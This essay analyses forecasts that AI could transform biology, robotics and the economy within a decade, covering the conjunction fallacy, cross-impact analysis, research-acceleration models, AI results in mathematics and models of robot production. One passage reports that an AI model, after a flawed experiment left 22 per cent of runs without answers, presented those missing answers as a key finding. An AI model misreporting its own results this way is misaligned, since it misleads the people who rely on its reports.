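The wording of a survey question can affect the result more than the care respondents take. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median date of 2047 for one definition of human-level AI and 2116 for another. Answers to two-part questions are also easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI poll, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happens, even odds that it arrives by 2050. Together these give only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so the date with even odds overall is later, probably in the late 2050s.

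### Why detail persuades

None of these methods alone gives the probability that biology, robotics and the economy will all change in the same decade. Scenarios seem to fill this gap because a good one shows how each development leads to the next, but they also make a particular mistake easy to make.

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, their name for judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. Every future with both an invasion and a break is also a future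 with a break, so the two together can't be more probable than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people judged how coherent the story was instead of counting the ways it could fail.

In a forecast that within a decade AI will design drugs, robots will run the laboratories and the savings will pay for more robots, each step makes the story easier to believe but is also another thing that has to go right.

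Multiplying the probabilities of the three changes gives too low a joint probability if AI would cause all of them, as a forecaster might argue. But even with a common cause, the joint probability can't exceed the probability of the least likely change. It is usually well below that limit, because AI might arrive and cure diseases while robots still can't do housework reliably.

### A worked example

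The size of the effect is easier to see with numbers. Those below are invented, and only the relations between them matter.

Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the period. If it arrives, the chances are 30 per cent for the change in biology, 50 per cent for robotics and 40 per cent for the economy. If it does not, they are 2, 5 and 2 per cent. Averaging over the two cases gives overall chances of 16 per cent for biology, 27.5 per cent for robotics and 21 per cent for the economy.

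Multiplying those overall chances as if the changes were independent gives 0.9 per cent for all three together. This is too low because AI would make all three more likely. If AI arrives, the chance of all three is 30 per cent × 50 per cent × 40 per cent, or 6 per cent. AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, so the overall chance of all three is about 3 per cent, including the very small chance that they happen without AI.

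Now suppose that biology and the economy also depend on robots. Given AI, capable robots raise the chance for biology to 45 per cent and for the economy to 70 per cent, and without them the chances fall to 15 and 10 per cent. Robots arrive in half the cases where AI does, so the average chances given AI are still 30 and 40 per cent, and the overall chances are also unchanged. The joint chance is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.7, or about 8 per cent.

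| Assumption | All three happen | None happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% | 48% |
| Common cause | 3% | 56% |
| Common cause and coupling | 8% | 65% |

Treating the changes as linked rather than independent makes a full transformation about nine times as likely, but it also raises the chance that none of the changes happens from about half to about two-thirds (last column). A government that took the joint forecast seriously would have to plan for both outcomes.

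Coupling can also be negative. If the robot industry outbid laboratories for machinery and staff, the chance for biology might fall to 15 per cent if robotics were transformed and rise to 45 per cent if it weren't. With everything else unchanged, the joint chance would be 2.6 per cent, slightly less than with no coupling. The three overall chances are the same in every version, so a reader can't tell from a table of separate forecasts for the three fields whether the joint chance is 1 per cent or 8 per cent.

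### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 as a method for forecasting events that affect one another. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces it to a promotional board game they made for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the odds of the other events.

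Cross-impact analysis uses a computer to estimate joint probabilities. Experts list the events and give each an initial probability. For every pair, they also estimate the new probability of each event if the other occurs. The program picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the others. For example, if one event raises the probability of another from 25 to 60 per cent, the second event's odds rise from 1 to 3 to 3 to 2, so the program multiplies them by 4.5. Once it has determined the outcome of every event, it starts again. After many rounds, it counts how often each event, or any combination, occurred.

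Forecasters can use the method to find some contradictions, because the chance of event 1 given event 2 can't be more than the chance of event 1 divided by the chance of event 2. In the invented example, biology has a 16 per cent chance and robotics 27.5 per cent, so the chance of biology given robotics is at most 58 per cent. An expert who answered 70 per cent would have to change one of the three numbers.

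The method does not reveal when a forecaster has mistaken a common cause for coupling. In the version of the example with no coupling, robots have no effect on biology. But learning only that robots had arrived would still raise the probability of the change in biology from 16 to 27 per cent, because their arrival would be evidence that AI had arrived too. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which proposes that AI companies use the method, notes that it establishes correlations and that other techniques are needed to identify causes. An analysis of the three changes would therefore need to include AI as a fourth event, or it would attribute AI's effects to robots.

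Gordon acknowledges other weaknesses. Ten events require 90 judgements and 40 require 1,560, and Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Tedium is no obstacle here, because four events require only 12. A bigger problem is that nobody has shown that people judge conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones.

The method also covers only pairs of events, and pairwise probabilities do not determine the probability that three events all happen. In the coupled example, the probabilities of each change and each pair allow a joint probability anywhere from about 5 to about 8 per cent. Asking about triples would remove this ambiguity, but the number of questions grows quickly as events are added.

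A later variant, cross-impact balance analysis, doesn't use probabilities. Experts score how strongly each development promotes or hinders the others, and a program keeps only the scenarios that don't contradict the scores. In an example from *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009), 2 of 243 scenarios remain. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies the method to the years up to 2050, with AI systems standing in for the experts. The remaining scenarios are internally consistent but, as Tversky and Kahneman's work shows, not necessarily probable.

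### The question nobody seems to have asked

No forecasting platform appears to have asked for the probability that longer lives, capable robots and a restructured economy will all arrive in the same ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest in spring 2026, when it asked its panel for the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario, but that question produces a date for an AI scenario rather than a joint probability for the three changes.

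A platform could easily ask for the chance that AI arrives, the chance of general-purpose robots if it does, the chance of biological enhancement given both, and the chance of economic restructuring given all of those. Multiplying the four answers would give the chance that AI arrives and the other three happen too. Scoring the forecasters would be harder. There would be no result until all three had happened or the ten years were up, and if AI did not arrive, the three conditional answers would never be tested.

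## The argument from automated research

Better drugs, better robots and faster growth all depend partly on research, and skilled researchers are scarce. If AI could do their work, research effort could rise in every field at once. This is the main argument that one cause would produce all three changes. It requires estimates of how much effort AI would add and how much progress that effort would bring, but not a prediction of which discoveries would come first.

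### An equation for research

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce from a given set of workers and machines, and g is the rate at which A grows. R is research effort, measured by the number of researchers, and k is a constant chosen so that the equation matches the observed rate of progress.

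The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. People who work on the same problems at the same time repeat some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. They set β at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, the same effort brings progress about a fifth as fast as before.

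Effort therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress steady. It has grown by about 4 per cent a year, and with these exponents technology then improves by 1.25 per cent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4). Over a century, that raises the level of technology about 3.5-fold.

The value of β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They found that research effort had grown about 20-fold since 1930 while technology advanced no faster. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

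MacAskill and Moorhouse already account for this effect, whose size is β, so it is not a further reason to doubt their forecast. The weakness is how far they extrapolate. They take an exponent derived from a 20-fold rise in effort, which Bloom and colleagues observed over most of a century, and apply it to a ten-million-fold rise in ten years.

### How a century fits into a decade

Their figure of 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort combines two trends. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5, for example, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Meanwhile, the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies of the same model to run each year as the year before.

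The copies count as researchers only once AI can do what researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this point parity, and in March 2025 they thought it likely within two decades and possible well within one. In their conservative case, power shortages then prevent any larger training runs, but each year the models still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running them doubles. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive case, it continues to grow 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold in a decade.

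They then work out how much effort a century in a decade would need:

1. Making progress ten times as fast from the first day takes about 21.5 times as much effort, because of crowding.
2. Ideas would also get harder to find ten times as fast. To keep up, effort would have to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which is about 29-fold over ten years.
3. Multiplying the two gives roughly 600-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double about every year, which is 1,000-fold.
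4. Experiments and equipment would not grow as fast as AI labour, so they add another factor of ten as a safety margin, making 10,000-fold.

Even the conservative case supplies a thousand times more than that. The paper later gives the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, which contradicts its table, but the conclusion does not depend on the larger number. Without the margin for experiments, the paper's equation turns the conservative case into more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

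### Changing one assumption at a time

The surplus is so large that moderate errors in the growth rates hardly affect the result, but errors in how AI effort turns into progress affect it much more. The table shows the equation's solution for the conservative case, followed by rows that each change one assumption. The first figure is slightly lower than MacAskill and Moorhouse's, probably because of small differences in method.

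| Assumption changed | Years of ordinary progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 280 |
| Laboratory staff and equipment do not grow at all, and account for 30% of research input | 170 |
| AI effort grows 3,000-fold instead of ten million-fold | 100 |
| People must still do 1% of research tasks | 80 |
| Each tenfold rise in effort adds a fixed amount to the pace instead of multiplying it | 40 |
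| People must still do 10% of research tasks | 35 |

The two rows about people show how much depends on the meaning of parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe it as the point at which AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. They also define it as the point at which AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. AI could reach these two points years apart. If an AI did half the tasks in every project, people could do the other half twice as fast, which would meet the second definition. A million more copies of that AI would then add nothing, because people would still have to do the other half.

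In the row where each tenfold rise adds a fixed amount, that amount is about 1.7 times today's pace. Research could work this way if AI quickly finished everything that can be done in parallel and then had to wait for experiments that can only be done in order. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that this possibility makes their conclusion much less clear. They report only the pace at the end of the decade, which is 13 times today's. The average over the decade is about seven times today's pace, and with ideas also getting harder to find, the decade brings about 40 years of progress, which would still be extraordinary but is less than a century's worth.

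AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) were divided on a similar argument, that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The typical respondent thought the argument had roughly even odds of being broadly correct, and gave explosive progress a 20 per cent chance within two years of human-level AI and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years.

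### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei reaches a similar speed-up for biology without an equation. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output gained from one more unit of an input. For example, an air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence, asking how much faster a task would go if whoever did it were smarter, and what else would slow it down.

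He names five limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments build on earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and being cleverer might not help much. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, habits and rules such as those for clinical trials. Fifth, the laws of physics limit what can be built, such as how many transistors fit on a chip.

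Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, AI might build a bigger particle accelerator, or find ways to use cells in a dish for research that now requires live animals. The laws of physics would be the only limits it could never get around. He is therefore forecasting how soon AI can get around the other limits, which is harder to estimate than how intelligent it will be.

The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that intelligence can increase much further. Asia Times reported that he compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" instead of making a tower taller, because gains become marginal beyond some point. This would be a serious problem for a forecast that relied on AI becoming vastly smarter than people. But MacAskill and Moorhouse rely mainly on the number of AI systems doing research, and Chollet accepts that machines have other advantages, including speed.

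### Could biology go ten times faster?

Amodei thinks about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as gene sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

If Amodei is right, and these discoveries drive exactly half of progress while the rest of biology keeps its present pace, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast. Five to ten years would then bring about 27 to 55 years of progress instead of 50 to 100. Amodei would reply that the rest would speed up too, because it mostly follows from the big discoveries. That is plausible, but much of that work takes place in laboratories and hospitals, where the limits he lists are strongest.

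His first reason for expecting ten times as many discoveries is that discoveries come from a small number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. But a scientist who makes one famous discovery also gains money, staff and a choice of collaborators, so later successes don't reflect skill alone. Ten times as many brilliant biologists also would not necessarily make ten times as many discoveries. Several teams were close to using CRISPR for gene editing in 2012, and one more team might have brought it forward by only a few months.

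The second reason is that many discoveries could have come earlier. Amodei's example is again CRISPR, which he describes as a part of the bacterial immune system known since the 1980s that took another 25 years to become a gene editor. But in 1987 biologists had only noticed the odd repeated DNA, and they did not demonstrate that it was part of an immune system until 2007. They worked out much of its purpose by matching it to viral DNA, using sequences that laboratories had not yet collected in 1987. Gene editing followed about five years after the 2007 experiment. Smarter researchers might well have saved several years, but probably not 25.

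Amodei also points out that promising work can be delayed for years because other scientists don't support it, as happened with mRNA vaccines. This is good evidence that discoveries are delayed, but weaker evidence that more intelligence would fix the problem, since the inventors already had the idea and lacked funding. AI would help more if it made promising ideas cheap enough to test without a grant.

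His argument about parallel work is stronger. Most of the major discoveries did not depend on one another, so with enough researchers, many such projects could run at once. One group could develop a new microscope while another developed a new gene therapy.

However, running more projects does not make any of them shorter. If a line of research needs a series of two-year mouse studies, each designed from the results of the last, only five will fit into a decade. If waiting for cells, animals and equipment takes up 30 per cent of a project's time, even instant thinking would make it only about three times as fast. A tenfold speedup is possible only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time. Amodei doesn't estimate this share.

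Starting ten times as many eight-year projects would eventually produce ten times as many results a year, but the first of the extra results would still take eight years to arrive. That delay would hardly matter over 30 years, but it could take up most of a ten-year forecast period.

### Replies about experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that experiments would slow progress, but they suggest several ways to reduce the delay. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiment, then reanalyse the results along with all the old data. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. Simulation could replace some experiments.

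The best evidence for simulation is AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Measuring them in laboratories would have taken millions of researcher-years. But a protein's shape is only part of what a drug designer needs to know, and AlphaFold could predict it because laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures it learned from. Comparable data do not exist for many questions about ageing, because nobody has yet given the treatment to people and followed them long enough to see the results.

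Their most general reply is that overall progress is an average, so large gains in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance at all. This is a reasonable defence of their own claim, but it weakens the case for a joint forecast, because a century of technological progress could then happen in a decade without anyone living longer. A forecaster who includes biology has to show that biology would be part of that progress.

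### What mathematics shows

Mathematics rarely requires experiments, so it comes closest to testing the argument without them. Its results in 2026 have been far better than most people expected. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. By that measure, mathematicians and AI together are solving famous problems more than 60 times as fast as before.

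AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives an older, similar baseline. It estimated that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remained unsolved a century after being proposed. At that rate, about a third of 1% of problems would have been solved in six months.

The work was also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day in October. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly one attempt in 11 succeeded. It reported full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent. Only about a fifth were counterexamples, so AI was mostly proving general statements instead of searching for a single exception. Each result took about three hours of computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost the same,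 each success cost at most about $11,000, enough to pay a mathematician for only a short time.

This strongly supports the first part of the argument. Once AI became good enough at one kind of research, its developers could run it on thousands of problems at once, and output jumped within months. MacAskill and Moorhouse had also predicted that mathematics would speed up more than most fields.

This was possible because a mathematical proof is the finished product, and a computer can often check it. Of the 372 results, 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs by machine. OpenAI could therefore succeed even if most of its attempts were wrong. Other sciences lack this advantage. A drug company given 4,000 plausible ideas, of which 372 were correct, would still have to test them in the laboratory to find the correct ones.

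Mathematicians had also spent decades writing down precise problems, and AI may have solved the easiest of them first. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November suggests that solvable problems remained after the October release, but six months is too short to tell whether the pace will last. Solving famous problems also does not necessarily raise A, the level of technology in the equation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One was a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, and he did not expect anyone to deploy it soon. But he expected practical uses to follow once mathematicians, or AI, had understood the new ideas.

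### Research that no computer can mark

If slow experiments were the only obstacle, AI should by now be good at any research done entirely on a computer. Epoch AI tested this on its own work, which includes planning studies, running experiments on AI models, designing charts and writing short articles. In the October round, six models attempted 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch sets for its staff. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement.

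GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person had to notice this mistake, whereas in mathematics a proof checker would reject one of that size. A million copies making similar mistakes would need a great many people to check their work.

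Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, even though two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results. The sample is small, with about eleven tasks from one organisation, but an AI would need to overcome these weaknesses to choose its own research. The mathematical results barely tested for them because people had already chosen the problems.

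Speed-ups in AI research have also been much smaller than in mathematics. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimated that AI tools made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Lifland and colleagues later estimated that AI was making AI progress as a whole 1.7 times as fast. AI companies have the best models and strong reasons to use them, so the lack of a tenfold speed-up there suggests that parity had not arrived by late 2026.

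The gap could close quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent in November, up from 65 per cent for the best models in October. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a large gain in under a month. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI now usually does it acceptably on the first try. But by Epoch's standard, a task that scores 82 per cent still fails, because a person has to find and fix what is wrong. In the equation, that person's work counts towards the share of research that AI cannot yet do, and even a share of 10 per cent would reduce the compressed century to about 35 years.

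## The argument from robots that build robots

Research produces designs, but someone still has to build them. If robots could do the physical work, factories could produce their own workforce, and output could grow as fast as robots could build more robots and factories. Forecasters call this accelerating growth of physical production an industrial explosion.

This argument requires AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and enough time for those robots to build more, but it doesn't require AI to discover anything. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for a self-reinforcing process is stronger for physical industry than for software. For a ten-year forecast, the main uncertainty is how long each round of robots takes to build the next.

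### From directed workers to autonomous factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. AI-directed human labour comes first because it requires no better robots. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches and advises them and reorganises the factory. Autonomous factories come next, with robots replacing the workers. If the factories together can make every part that new factories need, no single robot has to copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build almost anything.

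Davidson and Hadshar think directed labour alone could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: a factor of roughly 2 from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI has taken theirs. The product is 12, which they round down.

The factor of 3 looks too high. In the third part of a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder cites American data in which a factory near the top of its industry produces about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than an average one. Only about a third of the productivity gap between factories comes from things AI could fix, such as poor management. If better management adds 20 per cent instead of 200, the tenfold gain becomes roughly fivefold. Doubling the manual workforce also seems possible only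 in rich countries, since most workers elsewhere already do manual jobs. But even a twofold gain over ten years would raise physical output by 7 per cent a year without any new robots.

Nanotechnology matters much less for the coming decade. The estimate of its speed is based on how quickly animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but not that anyone could build machines that do so by 2036.

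### Why factories start later

Like most of the forecasters, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over mental work first. Office work produces documents and meeting notes that an AI can learn from, whereas recordings of physical work are expensive to collect. AI research also involves a narrower range of tasks than construction, for example.

They expect industry to move more slowly than AI, even after it starts. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. Copying is the bigger difference, since software can be copied quickly, but a company that had designed a perfect robot would still need years to build millions of them.

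Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the number of robots would take to double by comparing what factories produce with what the factories cost. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, so they could reproduce those assets in about two years. Running the factories day and night under AI direction might cut that to a year or less. Later doublings should be quicker, because experience makes robots cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before the doubling time halved, but they used figures from other industries because they found no trustworthy data on robots.

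Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between factories' output and their cost. Binder's own model also gives a doubling time of about a year, but the two estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Binder's growth calculation

Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from which industries. Government statisticians turn the answers into input-output tables. The latest cover 402 industries in 2017. One entry might give the value of the aluminium that goes into each dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

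Binder uses the tables to ask how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and nobody consumed anything. The condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the yearly output of every industry. Ax is the materials the industries use up, and Dx is the replacements they need for worn-out equipment. Bx is all the equipment they need to produce x, so gBx is the new equipment they must add each year to grow at the rate g.

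With only one industry, the calculation is simple division. Suppose the industry spends $50 of every $100 of output on materials and $5 on replacing equipment, leaving $45 for expansion. If producing $100 a year takes $75 of equipment, the industry can grow by 45 ÷ 75, or 0.6 a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles in about 14 months. These numbers are invented, but they give nearly the same answer as the full tables.

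With 402 industries, the growth rate depends on how large each one is. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix that lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate. In Binder's results for this mix, machinery rises from its present 1 per cent of American output to 17 per cent and construction from 5 to nearly 20 per cent, while most consumer industries shrink to almost nothing.

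The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the costs one at a time. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times. Running "around the clock" still allows for maintenance.

| Costs included, each row adding to the last | Present working hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace labour | 15 months | 11 months |
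| Ores get worse and energy costs more | 16 months | 12 months |
| Buildings take 6 months to come into use, equipment 1 month | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

Output doubles in about a year because factories cost little compared with the value of what they make in a year. The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would add little to growth without workers to staff the extra factories.

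Consumption makes the largest difference in the table, and the last row depends on a textbook rule for how much people choose to save. Binder's August article uses a simpler case in which people reinvest only half of output. Growth is then about half as fast, and both output and the supply of consumer goods double every 20 months. Binder thinks competition would push the reinvested share above half, because after two years a country that reinvested everything would have about twice the output of a rival that reinvested half. That seems a reasonable guess about an arms race, but voters might well prefer to consume more.

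The calculation is more sensitive to the price of robots and computing than the August article suggests. According to the article, a tenfold increase in their cost would not change the growth rate significantly. In the technical version, a tenfold increase lengthens the around-the-clock doubling time from 11 to 18 months. A tenfold error in the cost of computing is quite possible, because the model relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

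Growth could also be faster if the automated economy changed its production methods. Binder estimates that the doubling time would then fall to between four and eight months, assuming no delays for permits. Companies without human staff would not need offices, and cheap labour would make some old methods worth reviving, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers but less machinery.

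All these doubling times apply to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the path from the present American economy, which makes too few machines and too little metal to expand quickly. Because of these shortages, electricity output in his model takes about four years to double at first and about two years the next time. The slow start would take up much of the first decade after AGI.

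### Could a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

Binder calculates that a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks if it runs nonstop. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are generous. A robot that worked only 40 hours a week would take 25 weeks. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, which would double either payback time. The calculation also leaves out electricity, repairs and computing, and it holds the wage at $30 even though competition from robots would push it down.

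Still, if all this made the true payback time ten times as long, it would be about 14 months, which most companies would be very happy with. Investors would want to buy robots that could do the work, but the calculation doesn't show how soon such robots will exist.

It also does not show that the number of robots could double every six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar start from a similar calculation, in which a $100,000 robot does the work of six people and earns back its price in five months. But that price covers only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads the cost over perhaps ten years. To double the number of robots in one year, someone has to build another factory and recover its whole cost within that year. Allowing for this, they lengthen their estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, arguing that AI would replace the engineers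 and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. Their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of the initial doubling time, "on the order of a few years".

### How many robots people could build

Epoch AI started from the factories and parts that exist now. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. They made far more robotic arms, about 570,000, but that production was doubling only every eight years.

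Humanoid production has kept growing quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 shipments for the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reported that the total had already passed 38,000 by the end of September. But only 18 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to factories and warehouses, while over 60 per cent went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Demand from these uses could disappear long before production reached millions.

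Epoch AI asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027. It first looked at wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. After Russia invaded Ukraine, growth in world production of small piloted drones rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. In the cases Epoch considered most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to humanoid robots gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

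Epoch lowered this range after examining factories and parts. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but a comparable project outside China usually takes two years or more. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, and building them would take most of 2028.

The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears, which engineers call reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The typical humanoid in Epoch's estimate contains six planetary gearboxes, one type of reducer, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Epoch therefore puts the limit at 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming that nobody else buys any of the gearboxes. That is about eight times the pace of production in the third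 quarter of 2026. More dexterous hands would need many more gears, since Tesla's current design has around 50 actuators in each hand.

Suppliers can expand, because making reducers doesn't require the cleanrooms or extreme precision of chipmaking. Epoch judges 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. By its figures, torque sensors and position encoders would also run short at about 1.25 million a year, so even the lower range requires several suppliers to expand at once. The surge in demand is also an assumption. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), an ordinary market forecast, puts 2030 shipments at about 510,000.

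### From 5 million robots to a billion

Epoch AI and Binder give such different impressions because Epoch estimates how many robots people could build with ordinary factories and supply chains, while Binder models how fast an economy could expand once robots do all the building. Epoch mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots. A shortage of gears in 2030 would not refute Binder's model, since robots could make gears too. But a one-year doubling time is useful for predicting production in 2030 only if AGI arrives well before then.

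Binder's model and Epoch's estimates can be compared only for the first few years after AGI. If factories run around the clock, the number of robots in Binder's model passes 20 million in about year four. That is roughly consistent with Epoch's plausible range of 5 to 10 million humanoids produced per year after three years, but production of 1.5 to 3 million per year would leave the total well below 20 million.

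The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. If replacing most manual labour took 1 billion robots, the stock would have to grow 200-fold, or double about 7.6 times.

| Time for robot numbers to double | Time from 5 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|
| 8 years (growth of 9% a year, as in 2025) | 61 years |
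| 3 years (Epoch AI's average for robot production) | 23 years |
| 20 months (Binder, half of output reinvested) | 13 years |
| 1 year | 7.6 years |
| 1 year at first, halving after every third doubling | 4.9 years |
| 6 months | 3.8 years |

The target number of robots matters much less than the doubling time. A robot working around the clock might replace four workers, so 250 million robots could be enough instead of a billion, but that saves only two doublings. The starting number matters more. Most of the 5 million robots are fixed arms that could not build a factory, and reaching a billion from 100,000 capable robots would take 13.3 doublings. But the early doublings should be fast, because car factories could switch to making robots.

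Whether the forecast can come true by the end of 2036 depends heavily on when robots begin to copy themselves. If they began at the start of 2028, their number would have to double every 14 months to reach a billion by that deadline. If they began in 2030, it would have to double every 11 months from the outset.

### Tasks that robots can't do

Some tasks may be hard to automate, but Binder argues that workers freed from the other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks.

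The reply works only if the freed workers can do the jobs that are left. If a fifth of them had the skills and lived in the right places, production could grow only fourfold, or two doublings, before it stalled. The remaining tasks would presumably also be the hardest to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" and find that they severely slow GDP growth. But only weak links in industries such as construction, metals and machinery would hold back Binder's automated economy.

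### Energy, minerals and chips

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran on nuclear power at the costs projected for 2030 would double every 17 months instead of every 11. With solar power it would double every 18 months, but that figure assumes only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this is nowhere near enough, and Binder agreed, so an economy that ran on solar power would grow more slowly than the estimate.

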